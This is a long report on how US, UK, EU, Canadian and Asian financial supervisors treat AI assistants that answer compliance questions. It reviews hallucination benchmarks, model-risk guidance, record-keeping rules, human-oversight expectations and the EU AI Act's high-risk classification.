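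People still quote two earlier studies as if they described current products. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford study, tested commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on just over 200 questions about American law, some of them built on false premises. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it, a broader definition than the one used here.

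*FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023) tests models on questions about the public filings of listed US companies, not about regulation. In its best-known result, GPT-4-Turbo with a retrieval system gave a wrong answer or no answer to 81% of 150 sampled questions.

Both figures describe models that vendors have since replaced. The 11% failure rate of gpt-5.5 with basic RAG in the AI Act challenge is a better guide to what a 2026 model can do, but it comes from a different test. It therefore does not show how the same model would score on the Stanford questions or on FinanceBench, or how much of the apparent improvement comes from better models rather than easier questions.

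### Internal policies and the cost of an error

These tests all use public documents. The AI Act, or commentary on it, may have appeared many times in a model's training data, so the model can fall back on that knowledge when the search fails. It has no such knowledge of a bank's internal policy on personal phones. Deußer and colleagues list internal policies, tables and multilingual rulebooks among the things they did not test. Internal documents may also conflict with one another or with the law, and a firm may have no agreed answer to grade the assistant against.

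The questions are also tidier than those employees really ask. Each ObliQA question has an answer in the collection and often shares its wording. An employee may leave out the fact that decides which rule applies, or ask about something the rules do not cover. A test made only of answerable questions cannot measure how often an assistant invents an answer when it should say it has none.

No test measured the consequences of an error. In the AI Act challenge, an answer fails whether it says "not necessarily" instead of "no" or omits an entire category of regulated systems. FinanceBench's 81% combines wrong answers with refusals, although an officer may act on a wrong answer but will probably look up the rule after a refusal.

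## What do United States supervisors expect?

No federal supervisor in the United States has written a rule specifically for AI assistants that answer compliance questions. A firm's obligations depend partly on who supervises it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and some state banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most other state banks. FINRA and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversee brokers, and the SEC also oversees the larger investment advisers. Insurers are supervised mainly by the states.

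### The model guidance of April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the three banking agencies replaced SR 11-7, the model risk management guidance banks had worked under since 2011. The new guidance is SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdraws a 2021 statement on banks' anti-money-laundering models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdraws the handbook booklet on model risk management as well.

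Under SR 11-7, model developers had to test their methods, assess their data and document their work thoroughly, according to a summary on the website State of AI. People independent of the developers then validated the model by examining whether its design was sound, monitoring it in use and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. The board oversaw the process, and the bank kept an inventory of its models. Most of these elements remain in the new text, but the agencies now describe them as sound practice that each bank adapts to its own risks.

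The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the full text of SR 26-2, defines a model as a complex quantitative method or system that uses theory from statistics, economics or finance to produce numerical estimates from data. The consultancy Protiviti (2026) points out that the word "complex" is new. The exclusions for simple spreadsheet arithmetic and for rule-based software with no such theory behind it are also new. A compliance assistant would fit this definition poorly because it produces sentences, and a footnote explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It is less clear whether a hallucination detector counts as a model, since it may output a number.

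The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models or do business outside traditional community banking. The guidance excludes generative AI at banks of any size, so the threshold makes no difference for a compliance assistant.

The agencies also state that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Protiviti presents this as a change from 2011, when examiners could criticise a bank for falling short of the guidance. However, an OCC regulation, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, has formally barred examiners since 2021 from issuing a "matter requiring attention", a formal written criticism, for non-compliance with guidance.

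This protection has limits. Another footnote in SR 26-2 allows supervisory action for violations of law, and for unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) adds the word "alone" to the statement that non-compliance will not bring criticism. The OCC regulation also lets examiners cite guidance as an example of safe and sound conduct. Suppose an assistant tells staff at a national bank that they may delete suspicious activity reports after three years. If they do, the bank has broken the law, which requires keeping the reports for five years. An examiner who writes up the violation can cite guidance, such as that on vendor oversight, to show what better controls would look like.

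In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". Such a request invites public comment and imposes no duties. It had not appeared by July 9, 2026, when the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) described it as planned, and it is unclear whether the agencies have published it since. They issued an earlier request on AI in 2021.

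### What the exclusion leaves to the bank

In the footnote that excludes generative AI, the agencies also write that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide what controls it applies to tools outside the guidance. A bank therefore still has to decide how to govern a compliance assistant, but SR 26-2 does not specify which controls to use.

Bankers disagree about how much this demands. According to one of the American Banker opinion pieces, most commentators thought the exclusion meant the agencies were stepping back. The piece argues that existing risk management expectations still apply, and that the agencies left generative AI out because it changes too fast for a fixed framework. The footnote supports the first claim only in general terms. It confirms that banks need controls, but a duty to validate an assistant before use or to document its design in a particular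 way would be hard to derive from it.

A bank can still choose to apply the principles, and some of them suit a compliance assistant well. Under SR 26-2, a model's materiality depends on what the bank uses it for and how much the bank's decisions rely on it. The agencies generally regard models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements as riskier than others. By that logic, an assistant that interprets the law would deserve close attention even if only a few officers used it.

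Validation normally comes before first use. If an urgent need prevents this, the agencies suggest that the bank tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and restrict its use or monitor it more closely. They also accept that a validator cannot always examine the theory behind a model, and mention interpretability measures or comparison with other models as more practical options. Comparison is helpful for language models because a validator can compare two systems' answers without being able to explain how either works.

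Outcomes analysis, the comparison of a model's outputs with real events, is harder to apply to an assistant that answers legal questions. A bank can check a credit model's prediction against whether the borrower repays. A statement about what a rule requires usually has no later event to confirm it, unless a court or supervisor rules on the point. The bank would have to compare the assistant's answers with those of its own experts, who can disagree with one another.

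The agencies' 2023 guidance on third-party relationships is more relevant to an assistant bought from a vendor, and it applies whether or not the product is a "model". The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), a May report by several trade groups, called the guidance a strong foundation that did not need large-scale revisions. Similarly, under SR 26-2, a bank should try to understand how a vendor's model works and monitor whether it remains accurate, even if the vendor keeps its code and data secret.

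### What examiners already ask

Examiners are already asking about AI without waiting for new guidance. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on three people with knowledge of the matter. According to that report, by July the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in every routine examination, in writing and in person. The agencies treated this mainly as fact-finding and had not required particular practices.

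Examiners ask what technical limits a bank has placed on its systems, how human review works and whether someone can shut a system down. They ask which people or roles can step in when a system fails, and whether the bank has a documented backup plan. They also ask whether vendors and their subcontractors meet standards similar to the bank's own, and how the bank would separate itself from a compromised supplier.

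One of these questions, whether an AI tool draws on information it is not authorised to use, matters particularly for compliance assistants because a compliance department's files may include open investigations and correspondence with supervisors. If the bank indexes everything in one collection and does not check each user's access rights, an employee who asks an innocent question could receive a passage from a file about a colleague. This might breach confidentiality even if the answer is fully grounded.

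Officials and commentators differ on whether the existing tools suffice. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that "we should assess whether our supervisory guidance is fit for the future". In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), Patrick Harker, a former head of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is more confident that examiners have tools they can use now.

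Examiners' general instructions have also become narrower. On August 27, 2026, the OCC and FDIC finalised standards that direct examiners to focus on material financial risks and limit how far back they look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). An incomplete log of an internal assistant's answers will rarely be a material financial risk by itself, so these examiners seem unlikely to pursue it unless it is linked to something more serious.

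### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

In May 2026, the law firm Goodwin interpreted an OCC report on banking risks as a hint that guidance on governing AI was coming (*OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon*, 2026). On November 4, the OCC published Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), a document for its own examiners. The title follows an executive order that told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence."

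The OCC's framework sets no expectations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that it contains no enforceable standards and that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. The OCC issued the framework alone, so it does not bind examiners at the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

It does, however, cover the systems that SR 26-2 left out. The OCC says in a footnote that the April guidance still applies to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and that the new framework is more applicable to generative and agentic AI. The framework has sixteen components, from permitted use to internal audit. For most of them, the OCC describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. It says more firmly, as a general point, that a bank should identify, measure, monitor and control the risks that AI adds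 to existing categories, such as compliance risk.

#### Risk tiers

The OCC scales its scrutiny to what could happen if a system fails or someone misuses it. Its illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers starts from the possible consequences, how much authority the bank has given the system to act, and how closely people oversee it, while technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

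Like the drafting tool, a compliance assistant cannot delete a recording or file a report itself, but an officer may use its answer to set a rule that the bank's systems then apply thousands of times. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists reversibility among the factors a bank may consider when it classifies a use. If a wrong answer leads the bank to delete records, it cannot get them back, so the same assistant can belong in different tiers depending on the question.

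#### Explainability and documentation

Explainability appears in the same list of factors. A bank that cannot explain a system's outputs may have reason to place it in a higher tier and control it more tightly, but this is a weaker demand than requiring an explanation for every output. In its component on compliance, the OCC also warns that AI's complexity and opacity can make it harder to see how a legal requirement applies or to explain an outcome. It adds that AI may help banks comply, and that their legal obligations are the same whether or not they use it.

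Much of the documentation the OCC describes concerns the system as a whole. Before deployment and after a material change, a bank may record what the system is and is not for, who may use it, and which data it can reach. It may also record when a person must review an output or suspend the system. For example, a bank could record that its compliance assistant covers federal banking law but not state law, and that any answer about deleting records goes to the legal department first.

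The data governance component covers individual answers. As Morrison Foerster describes it, a bank may consider the data its AI creates as well as the data the bank supplies, including prompts, outputs, embeddings and logs. The bank then has to think about who can read these records and how long to keep them. This can conflict with the privacy component, which includes collecting as little personal data as possible and deleting it when appropriate. A log that stores every question in full will help an auditor, but it may also contain the names of customers under investigation.

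The OCC groups documentation and auditability with testing, vendor risk and internal audit under the heading "Assurance", which is meant to provide evidence that a bank's controls continue to work. A stored answer with its sources and the reviewer's decision would be such evidence, but a policy stating that staff review answers shows only what the bank intended.

#### Testing and monitoring

The range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. The OCC considers some principles of model risk management instructive for generative AI, although it excluded such systems from the model guidance in April. A bank may adapt these principles to systems that give different answers to the same question or that a vendor updates continuously. An examiner could therefore ask about independent validation of an assistant even though SR 26-2 does not cover it.

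The OCC says monitoring may address both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. Rare events matter for compliance answers because an average can hide the most harmful errors. An assistant that answers 95% of questions correctly may still be unacceptable if the other 5% includes most of the questions about exceptions to retention periods. A bank would have to track errors by type of question to notice this.

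### A person in the loop or on the loop

The framework distinguishes two kinds of human control. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it or the system acts on it. With a human on the loop, the system runs without approval at each step while a person actively monitors it and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The choice may depend on the possible consequences, whether errors can be reversed, how autonomous the system is and how many outputs it produces.

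For a compliance assistant, the first kind could mean that a compliance officer approves each answer before the employee who asked sees it. That would be slow for a broker who needs to know within minutes whether he can take an order on his mobile phone. Under the second kind, the employee would receive the answer at once, and a reviewer would monitor answers as they went out, sample some and switch off a topic if errors appeared. A reviewer who reads a sample at the end of the month would not meet the OCC's description, because employees would already have acted on the answers.

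It is less obvious whether the employee who asks the question can be the human in the loop. An officer who reads the cited provision before deciding whether to rely on the answer has reviewed it before use, but an employee who just follows the answer has not, even if the firm's policy makes users responsible for checking. Whether people who check catch the errors is a separate, empirical question.

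The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and discloses in a footnote that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. This review meets the OCC's own definition of a human in the loop.

### Brokers and advisers

Brokers face firmer rules. FINRA Rule 3110 requires every member firm to maintain a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities laws and FINRA rules, and to put its supervisory procedures in writing. In a 2024 notice, FINRA reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. It added that a firm using generative AI in its supervisory system should have procedures that cover, among other things, the model's reliability and accuracy.

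An assistant that tells representatives what they may do is arguably part of the firm's supervisory system under Rule 3110. The rule requires that system to be "reasonably designed", so one wrong answer would not by itself put the firm in breach. A firm that deployed an assistant without testing it, or ignored complaints about its answers, would find its design harder to defend.

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, gives an example of hallucination that a compliance assistant could produce: misinterpreting rules, regulations or policies. FINRA defines hallucination as inaccurate or misleading information presented as fact, so a claim supported by an outdated source would also count. FINRA suggests that firms log prompts and outputs, record model versions and have people review outputs. It also warns that AI agents' multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace. The report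 creates no new duties, but it shows which weaknesses FINRA's examiners have in mind.

Record-keeping is the least settled part. SEC Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep communications sent and received that relate to their business, including internal ones, for at least three years. Starting in 2021, the SEC fined dozens of firms for failing to keep their employees' text messages. Those cases concerned messages between people, and it is debatable whether a question typed into an assistant counts as a "communication".

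An exchange with an assistant is arguably a business communication, because the rule covers internal memoranda and an exchange about a customer's order may contain the same information as an email to the compliance department. But a question to an assistant also resembles a search query, which firms do not usually archive as correspondence. The firm's duty is clear once someone passes the answer on. If an officer pastes it into an email to the trading desk, the email is a business communication that the firm must keep. If she writes it into the compliance manual, the firm must keep that version of the manual until three years after it stops using it.

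Rule 17a-4 therefore captures what people do with an answer more reliably than how the assistant produced it. A firm could satisfy the rule by keeping the officer's email and still be unable to say which passages the assistant had retrieved. Identifying those passages would require the kind of log that FINRA merely suggests.

Investment advisers have a narrower duty for communications. SEC Rule 204-2 requires them to keep, generally for five years, written communications about matters such as investment advice, moving client funds and placing orders. An employee's question about a retention period would usually fall outside this list. But SEC Rule 206(4)-7 requires advisers to adopt written compliance policies and review them every year, and Rule 204-2 requires them to keep records of the review. If an adviser relies on an assistant to carry out its policies, testing the assistant seems a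 natural part of that review, and the adviser would then have to keep the test results too.

### Which duties bind today

None of these instruments requires an assistant to cite its sources or a firm to explain how a language model produced an answer. The binding duties concern the firm's conduct, its supervision of staff and certain records.

| Instrument | Applies to | Status | Effect on a compliance assistant |
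|---|---|---|---|
| The law that the answer is about | All firms | Binding | The firm is in breach if it follows a wrong answer and breaks the rule |
| Prohibition on unsafe or unsound practices | Banks | Binding | Serious failures of control can lead to supervisory action |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Brokers | Binding | An assistant used in supervision must fit within a reasonably designed system |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Brokers | Binding | Covers emails and manuals that use an answer; unclear for prompts and raw outputs |
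| SEC Rules 206(4)-7 and 204-2 | Investment advisers | Binding | Require written policies, an annual review and certain records |
| SR 26-2 / OCC Bulletin 2026-13 | Banks | Guidance | Excludes generative AI, though a bank can borrow its principles |
| 2023 third-party guidance | Banks | Guidance | Relevant if the bank buys the assistant from a vendor |
| FINRA's 2024 notice and 2026 report | Brokers | Guidance | Suggest logs, version records and human review |
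| OCC Bulletin 2026-54 | OCC examiners | No expectations for banks | Lists considerations that examiners may raise |

The last row is where a bank is most likely to misjudge its position. Morrison Foerster accepts that the framework creates no expectations but argues that it shows what OCC examiners may consider, including human oversight, testing and vendor management. That reading is reasonable because the OCC wrote the framework for examiners, who were already asking about several of the same subjects in July. A national bank that cannot answer such a question has not broken a rule, but it may have to explain the gap if its assistant later contributes to a violation, and by then it will be too late to create the missing records.

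## What do supervisors in the United Kingdom, the European Union, Canada and Asia expect?

Supervisors outside the United States have not written rules for compliance assistants either. They differ mainly in which AI systems their general rules cover. Canadian guidance that takes effect in May 2027 will probably treat a bank's assistant as a model, whereas the American model guidance excludes generative AI. The EU has a binding AI law with detailed duties on logs and human oversight, but those duties don't apply to most compliance assistants. The UK relies on rules older than the technology and on the senior managers who are accountable for compliance with them.

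### The UK's examples of good and poor practice

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has repeatedly declined to write rules for AI. In the speech *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation*, it summed up its policy as "no new rules" and promised examples of good and poor practice instead. FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi (2026) argued in a June speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, that AI was evolving faster than traditional regulation. The law firm Burges Salmon (2026) quotes his condition that "accountability for regulated activities and outcomes must remain clear".

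The FCA published the examples on 19 October 2026 in *AI in financial services* (2026). It drew them from its supervisory work, its discussions with firms and its AI Lab, where firms test their systems with the regulator's support. According to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the examples cover governance and accountability, operational resilience, and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

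An internal assistant can matter in all three. If it tells call-centre staff that they need not offer extra help to a recently bereaved customer, she suffers even though she never used the assistant. But the uses that firms tested live in the AI Lab in 2026 included payments, financial advice and credit scores, so the examples may not cover a staff tool for looking up rules.

The FCA meant the examples to help firms apply existing rules, and they create no new duty to cite sources or store answers. Lawyers disagree about how much they clarify. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues that they do little to clarify what the FCA expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). Latham & Watkins finds them definite enough that it advises firms to compare each AI use with them and prepare evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law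 firm, had advised in June that firms should be able to show how their AI governance works in practice.

Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports a stronger warning from lawyers, who expect supervisory and enforcement action over failings the FCA has detected at more than 200 firms. Lawyers have a commercial interest in such warnings. An enforcement case would also have to rest on a binding rule rather than an example. One candidate is the FCA's requirement that firms keep orderly records of their business and internal organisation, sufficient for the regulator to monitor compliance. It is uncertain whether this requirement, or the EU rule on which it is based, covers an internal question that nobody acted on.

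### Reliance on providers

On 24 April 2026, the FCA published findings from its work with about 140 firms during 2025. MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reports that firms found it a "challenge" to judge whether their suppliers' use of AI fitted their own risk frameworks. The FCA added no new expectations at that point. In October, it warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*).

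In March, the FCA named asset managers' reliance on third-party providers as a source of concentration risk, according to *AI in asset management*, a summary by the accountancy firm Buzzacott. The FCA also expected asset managers using AI to have clear governance and oversight. For a compliance assistant, concentration could mean that a change to one provider's model alters the answers staff receive at many firms in the same week. A firm can detect such a change by regularly asking the assistant a fixed set of questions, even if the provider discloses nothing.

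The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy agentic products in finance. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA emphasises ‘consumer transparency’ in AI expectations*, reports that firms must communicate transparently. Transparency matters most where an agent deals with customers. An internal assistant that plans its own searches is agentic in a limited sense, and a mistaken search is less serious than a mistaken payment. The risk would be greater if the firm let the assistant change its archive's deletion settings as well as answer questions about them.

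### The Mills Review

The FCA published the fullest British discussion of records and testing on 6 July 2026, in a review of AI in retail finance led by Sheldon Mills. Its seven recommendations are addressed to the FCA's board, so they do not bind firms. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), the review places AI systems on a "spectrum of autonomy" that ranges from people performing each task with some help to people setting limits and observing the results.

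According to the review, a model may respond differently to similar questions, which makes it hard to establish afterwards how and why it gave a particular answer.

The review finds that validating a general-purpose model once is not enough, because its behaviour can change or deteriorate. Firms will need to monitor these models in use and control both the model and the system around it. The review also recommends that the FCA learn to evaluate AI systems itself and stop relying solely on assessments by firms and providers.

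It is more flexible about explanation. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, a law firm's summary, lists "explainability where needed" with auditability, testing and monitoring as things that will let firms deploy AI more confidently. The phrase does not specify when an explanation is needed. For a compliance assistant, a sensible test is whether someone will act on the answer without consulting anyone else.

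Under the review, firms should allow more automation for tasks that are routine or easy to reverse, and apply stronger controls to material actions. The OCC's framework for its examiners takes a similar approach.

### Which senior manager?

No firm that spoke to the Mills Review argued for changing the Senior Managers regime, the UK rules that make managers personally accountable. But many wanted to know how it applies as AI becomes more autonomous. The review recommended that the FCA clarify how managers can show that they took "reasonable steps".

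The regime has no prescribed responsibility for AI. At larger firms, one senior manager typically oversees compliance and another oversees operations and technology, so an assistant that the technology department buys and compliance officers use is not clearly either manager's responsibility. If it gives a wrong answer because an old rulebook was still in the index, each manager could plausibly say that the other was responsible for updating the index. A firm can prevent this by recording who owns the sources, who owns the software and who can suspend the service. The statement of responsibilities it must already keep for each senior manager is a natural place to record who owns the sources and who can suspend the service.

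### A broader definition of a model

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, has its own model risk guidance, Supervisory Statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. It sets expectations rather than rules. It applies to UK banks, building societies and large investment firms that have approval to use internal models to calculate regulatory capital. It does not cover insurers, most brokers and asset managers, or many smaller banks.

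Under the PRA's definition, a model is any quantitative method that uses theory from fields such as mathematics, statistics or economics to turn input data into output. Unlike the American definition, the PRA's covers qualitative output. A language model uses statistics to produce text, so a bank could reasonably classify its compliance assistant as a model, although the PRA wrote the statement mainly for other kinds of system.

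If the bank does so, it should enter the assistant in its model inventory, rate its importance and complexity, and have people independent of the developers validate it. A named senior manager should have overall responsibility for the bank's model risk framework. Explainability affects the complexity rating, so an assistant whose answers are hard to explain may receive closer scrutiny but is not prohibited. A bank that buys the assistant should also validate its own use of it, since a vendor's test on public legislation would not be enough if the bank has loaded its internal policies.

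### Is a compliance assistant high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act classifies most systems by their intended purpose, so the same language model can be high-risk in one product and not in another. Annex III lists the high-risk purposes, including two aimed at finance: evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals or setting their credit scores, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. An assistant that tells an employee how long to keep call recordings falls under neither entry.

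A separate entry covers systems that help research and interpret the law, as a compliance assistant does, but only if they are intended for use by judicial authorities or on their behalf, or in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution. A bank's legal department is neither a court nor an arbitrator, so an ordinary tool for looking up rules is usually outside the high-risk category.

That can change as the firm adds functions. When a loan officer asks what the affordability rules require, the assistant retrieves the rules and the officer applies them. If the firm then connects the assistant to customer files and lets staff ask whether a particular applicant can afford a loan, the assistant may be evaluating creditworthiness. A similar change could occur if a health insurer's assistant began to suggest a premium for a named person.

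The Act exempts some systems in the listed areas if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. The exemption never covers a system that profiles individuals, and profiling includes automated evaluation of a person's economic situation. A loan assistant that analyses an applicant's income and debts would therefore probably not qualify, even if it only prepares the officer's decision.

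Annex III also covers employment, including AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. An AI system that scores employees on the questions they ask the assistant, for example to find those who seem careless about the rules, may therefore be high-risk. Storing the questions to audit the assistant is not this kind of monitoring.

A firm that repurposes a bought assistant in one of these ways can also take on legal duties that would otherwise fall on the vendor. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. The firm should therefore check the classification when it buys the product and again whenever it connects a new data source or permits a new kind of question.

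### The duties for high-risk systems

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by EU product-safety law, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Many articles and vendors' pages still give the original date of 2 August 2026.

Some of the Act's other duties did start in August 2026, including one that requires providers to ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Staff who open a tool labelled as an AI assistant will rarely need a further notice.

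For a system that is high-risk, such as the loan assistant, five articles are particularly relevant:

- **Article 12** requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes, and support monitoring by the provider and the firm using the system. The article does not require the system to store every passage it retrieves.
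- **Article 13** requires enough transparency for the firm to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain an output.
- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand its limitations, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests.
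- **Article 26** applies to the firm using the system. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Financial institutions keep them with the documentation that financial services law already requires.
- **Article 86** gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The firm must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision itself.

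Article 86 is in a separate chapter from the other four articles, so its start date is less clear. In practice it applies only once a system is classified as high-risk, and the Omnibus postponed the classification rules too, so it seems to have little effect before December 2027.

A rejected applicant could then ask whether the assistant assessed her income and how much that contributed to the refusal, but the right to an explanation will not require the bank to show how a language model's internal calculations produced a sentence. This article also gives her no right to an explanation of the answer an employee received about call recordings, because that answer was not a decision about her.

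These five duties do not apply to a compliance assistant outside the high-risk category. A firm may still adopt some of them as its own policy, though applying all five would be excessive for a tool that only finds documents.

### What DORA and MiFID add

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, covers an assistant whether or not it is high-risk under the AI Act. A hosted assistant normally counts as an ICT service. The firm must list the contract in its register of technology suppliers, and the contract must cover, among other things, where the supplier processes data and how the firm can end the arrangement.

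DORA requires more if the service supports a "critical or important function". The definition includes functions whose failure would materially impair the firm's compliance with its obligations under financial services law. Whether this covers an assistant depends on how the firm uses it. If officers use it to find provisions they then read themselves, they can use the official website during an outage. But if the firm relies on the assistant's answers to run its compliance controls, the assistant may well support a function that meets the definition. The firm would then need an exit plan and contractual rights to inspect and audit the supplier.

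These rights concern the security and continuity of the service more than the quality of each answer. An answer that misreads an exception does not fit well into DORA's definition of an ICT incident, which covers events that compromise the security of systems. DORA also does not require citations. But audit and access rights can help a firm obtain logs that only the vendor holds, provided its contract specifies them before a dispute arises.

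Under MiFID II, Article 72 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565 governs the form of the records that investment firms must keep. Supervisors must be able to access the records readily. Any corrections, and the contents before each correction, must be visible, and it must be impossible to alter the records in any other way. The regulation's annex lists the minimum records firms must keep, which include compliance reports but not answers from AI assistants.

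The result is similar to that under the American rule for brokers. If an officer copies an answer into a compliance report, the firm has to keep the report, but it does not clearly have to keep the retrieved passages or the model's settings.

### Statements by the EU's financial authorities

The three EU financial services authorities have each published material on AI. In a 2024 public statement, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) told firms that provide retail investment services how MiFID II applies to AI. ESMA expects them to keep records of how they use AI, including data sources, algorithms and changes over time. The statement also covers staff use of public chatbots without managers' knowledge. An approved assistant with logging might help reduce such use.

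The European Banking Authority (EBA) compared the AI Act with EU banking and payments law in November 2025 and found no significant contradictions. The comparison focused on credit assessment, so it provides little information about tools that answer legal questions.

The most relevant statement for insurers is an August 2025 opinion from the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), addressed to national supervisors and based on existing insurance law. It covers insurers' AI systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, which include most internal assistants. It calls for governance proportionate to risk, records that support traceability, human oversight, and explanations suited to their audience.

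An insurer's supervisor may therefore still ask about records and explanations even if the insurer concludes that its assistant is not high-risk. However, the opinion itself imposes no legal duty and allows light controls on a low-risk tool.

### Canada's Guideline E-23

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published its final Guideline E-23 on model risk management in September 2025. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to federally regulated financial institutions, including banks and insurers. OSFI's guidelines are not legislation, but OSFI assesses institutions against them.

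E-23 defines a model as an application of theoretical, empirical or judgmental assumptions or statistical techniques, expressly including AI methods, that processes input data to generate results. The results need not be numbers. A RAG assistant uses AI to turn a question and a document collection into an answer, so it appears to meet the definition. If a bank uses the same assistant in Toronto and New York, it could fall under Canada's model guidance but not the American guidance.

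The institution will be expected to identify its models, keep an inventory of them and give each one a risk rating. The rating determines how much documentation, review and monitoring the model needs. People independent of its development should review each model, and the institution should manage it from design to retirement. The guideline also covers an assistant bought from a vendor.

OSFI's Guideline E-23 calls for explainability in proportion to risk, without requiring an institution to prove how a language model arrived at each sentence. Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, wrote in July that banks and insurers had under a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions, which conveys the urgency but suggests too strict a standard. For a compliance assistant, an institution might meet the guideline with documented sources,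 test results by topic, known limitations and a record of changes. Whether OSFI will accept this for a high-risk use will become clearer only after its supervisors start applying the guideline.

### Singapore and Hong Kong

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, covering generative AI and AI agents. It took comments until the end of January 2026. Under the proposal, firms would have a twelve-month transition period after MAS issues the final version. It is unclear whether MAS has since issued it.

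Under the proposal, an institution would identify and inventory its uses of AI, then assess each one by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. Controls on explainability, human oversight, testing and third parties would depend on that assessment. Reliance is the factor most likely to raise a compliance assistant's rating, because staff would depend on it to interpret the law, even if they use the same model to draft emails. MAS guidelines are not legally binding, but how well an institution follows them can affect MAS's assessment of its risk.

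Hong Kong has separate guidance for banks and for securities firms. In August 2024, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) issued a circular on generative AI that focuses on consumer protection. For customer-facing uses, the HKMA expects banks to keep a human in the loop during the early stage of deployment. Its general AI principles of 2019 are more relevant to an assistant used only by compliance staff, which is outside the circular's focus. These principles call for an appropriate level of explainability, rigorous validation, and enough logs and documentation for an audit.

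The Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) followed in November 2024 with a circular for the firms it licenses. The circular took effect immediately and covers senior management's responsibilities, model risk, cybersecurity and third-party providers. The SFC treats the use of language models for investment recommendations, advice or research as high-risk and expects a person to check that the output of such uses is factually accurate before it reaches the user.

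A question about call recordings does not involve investment advice. But if a representative asks whether a fund is suitable for a client and forwards the assistant's reply, the SFC's stricter expectations could apply, even though the firm introduced the tool for internal compliance. The firm could block suitability questions or require a qualified person to review the answers.

### The case for accepting limited explainability

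Much of this guidance asks for explainability in proportion to risk without specifying what a firm should do when a useful system cannot be explained well. The Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, addressed this in *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper by Fernando Pérez-Cruz, Jermy Prenio, Fernando Restoy and Jeffery Yong. They observe that existing model guidance often requires explainability indirectly, because a firm has to document a model's theory and have a validator challenge it. Both are hard to do with a complex AI model.

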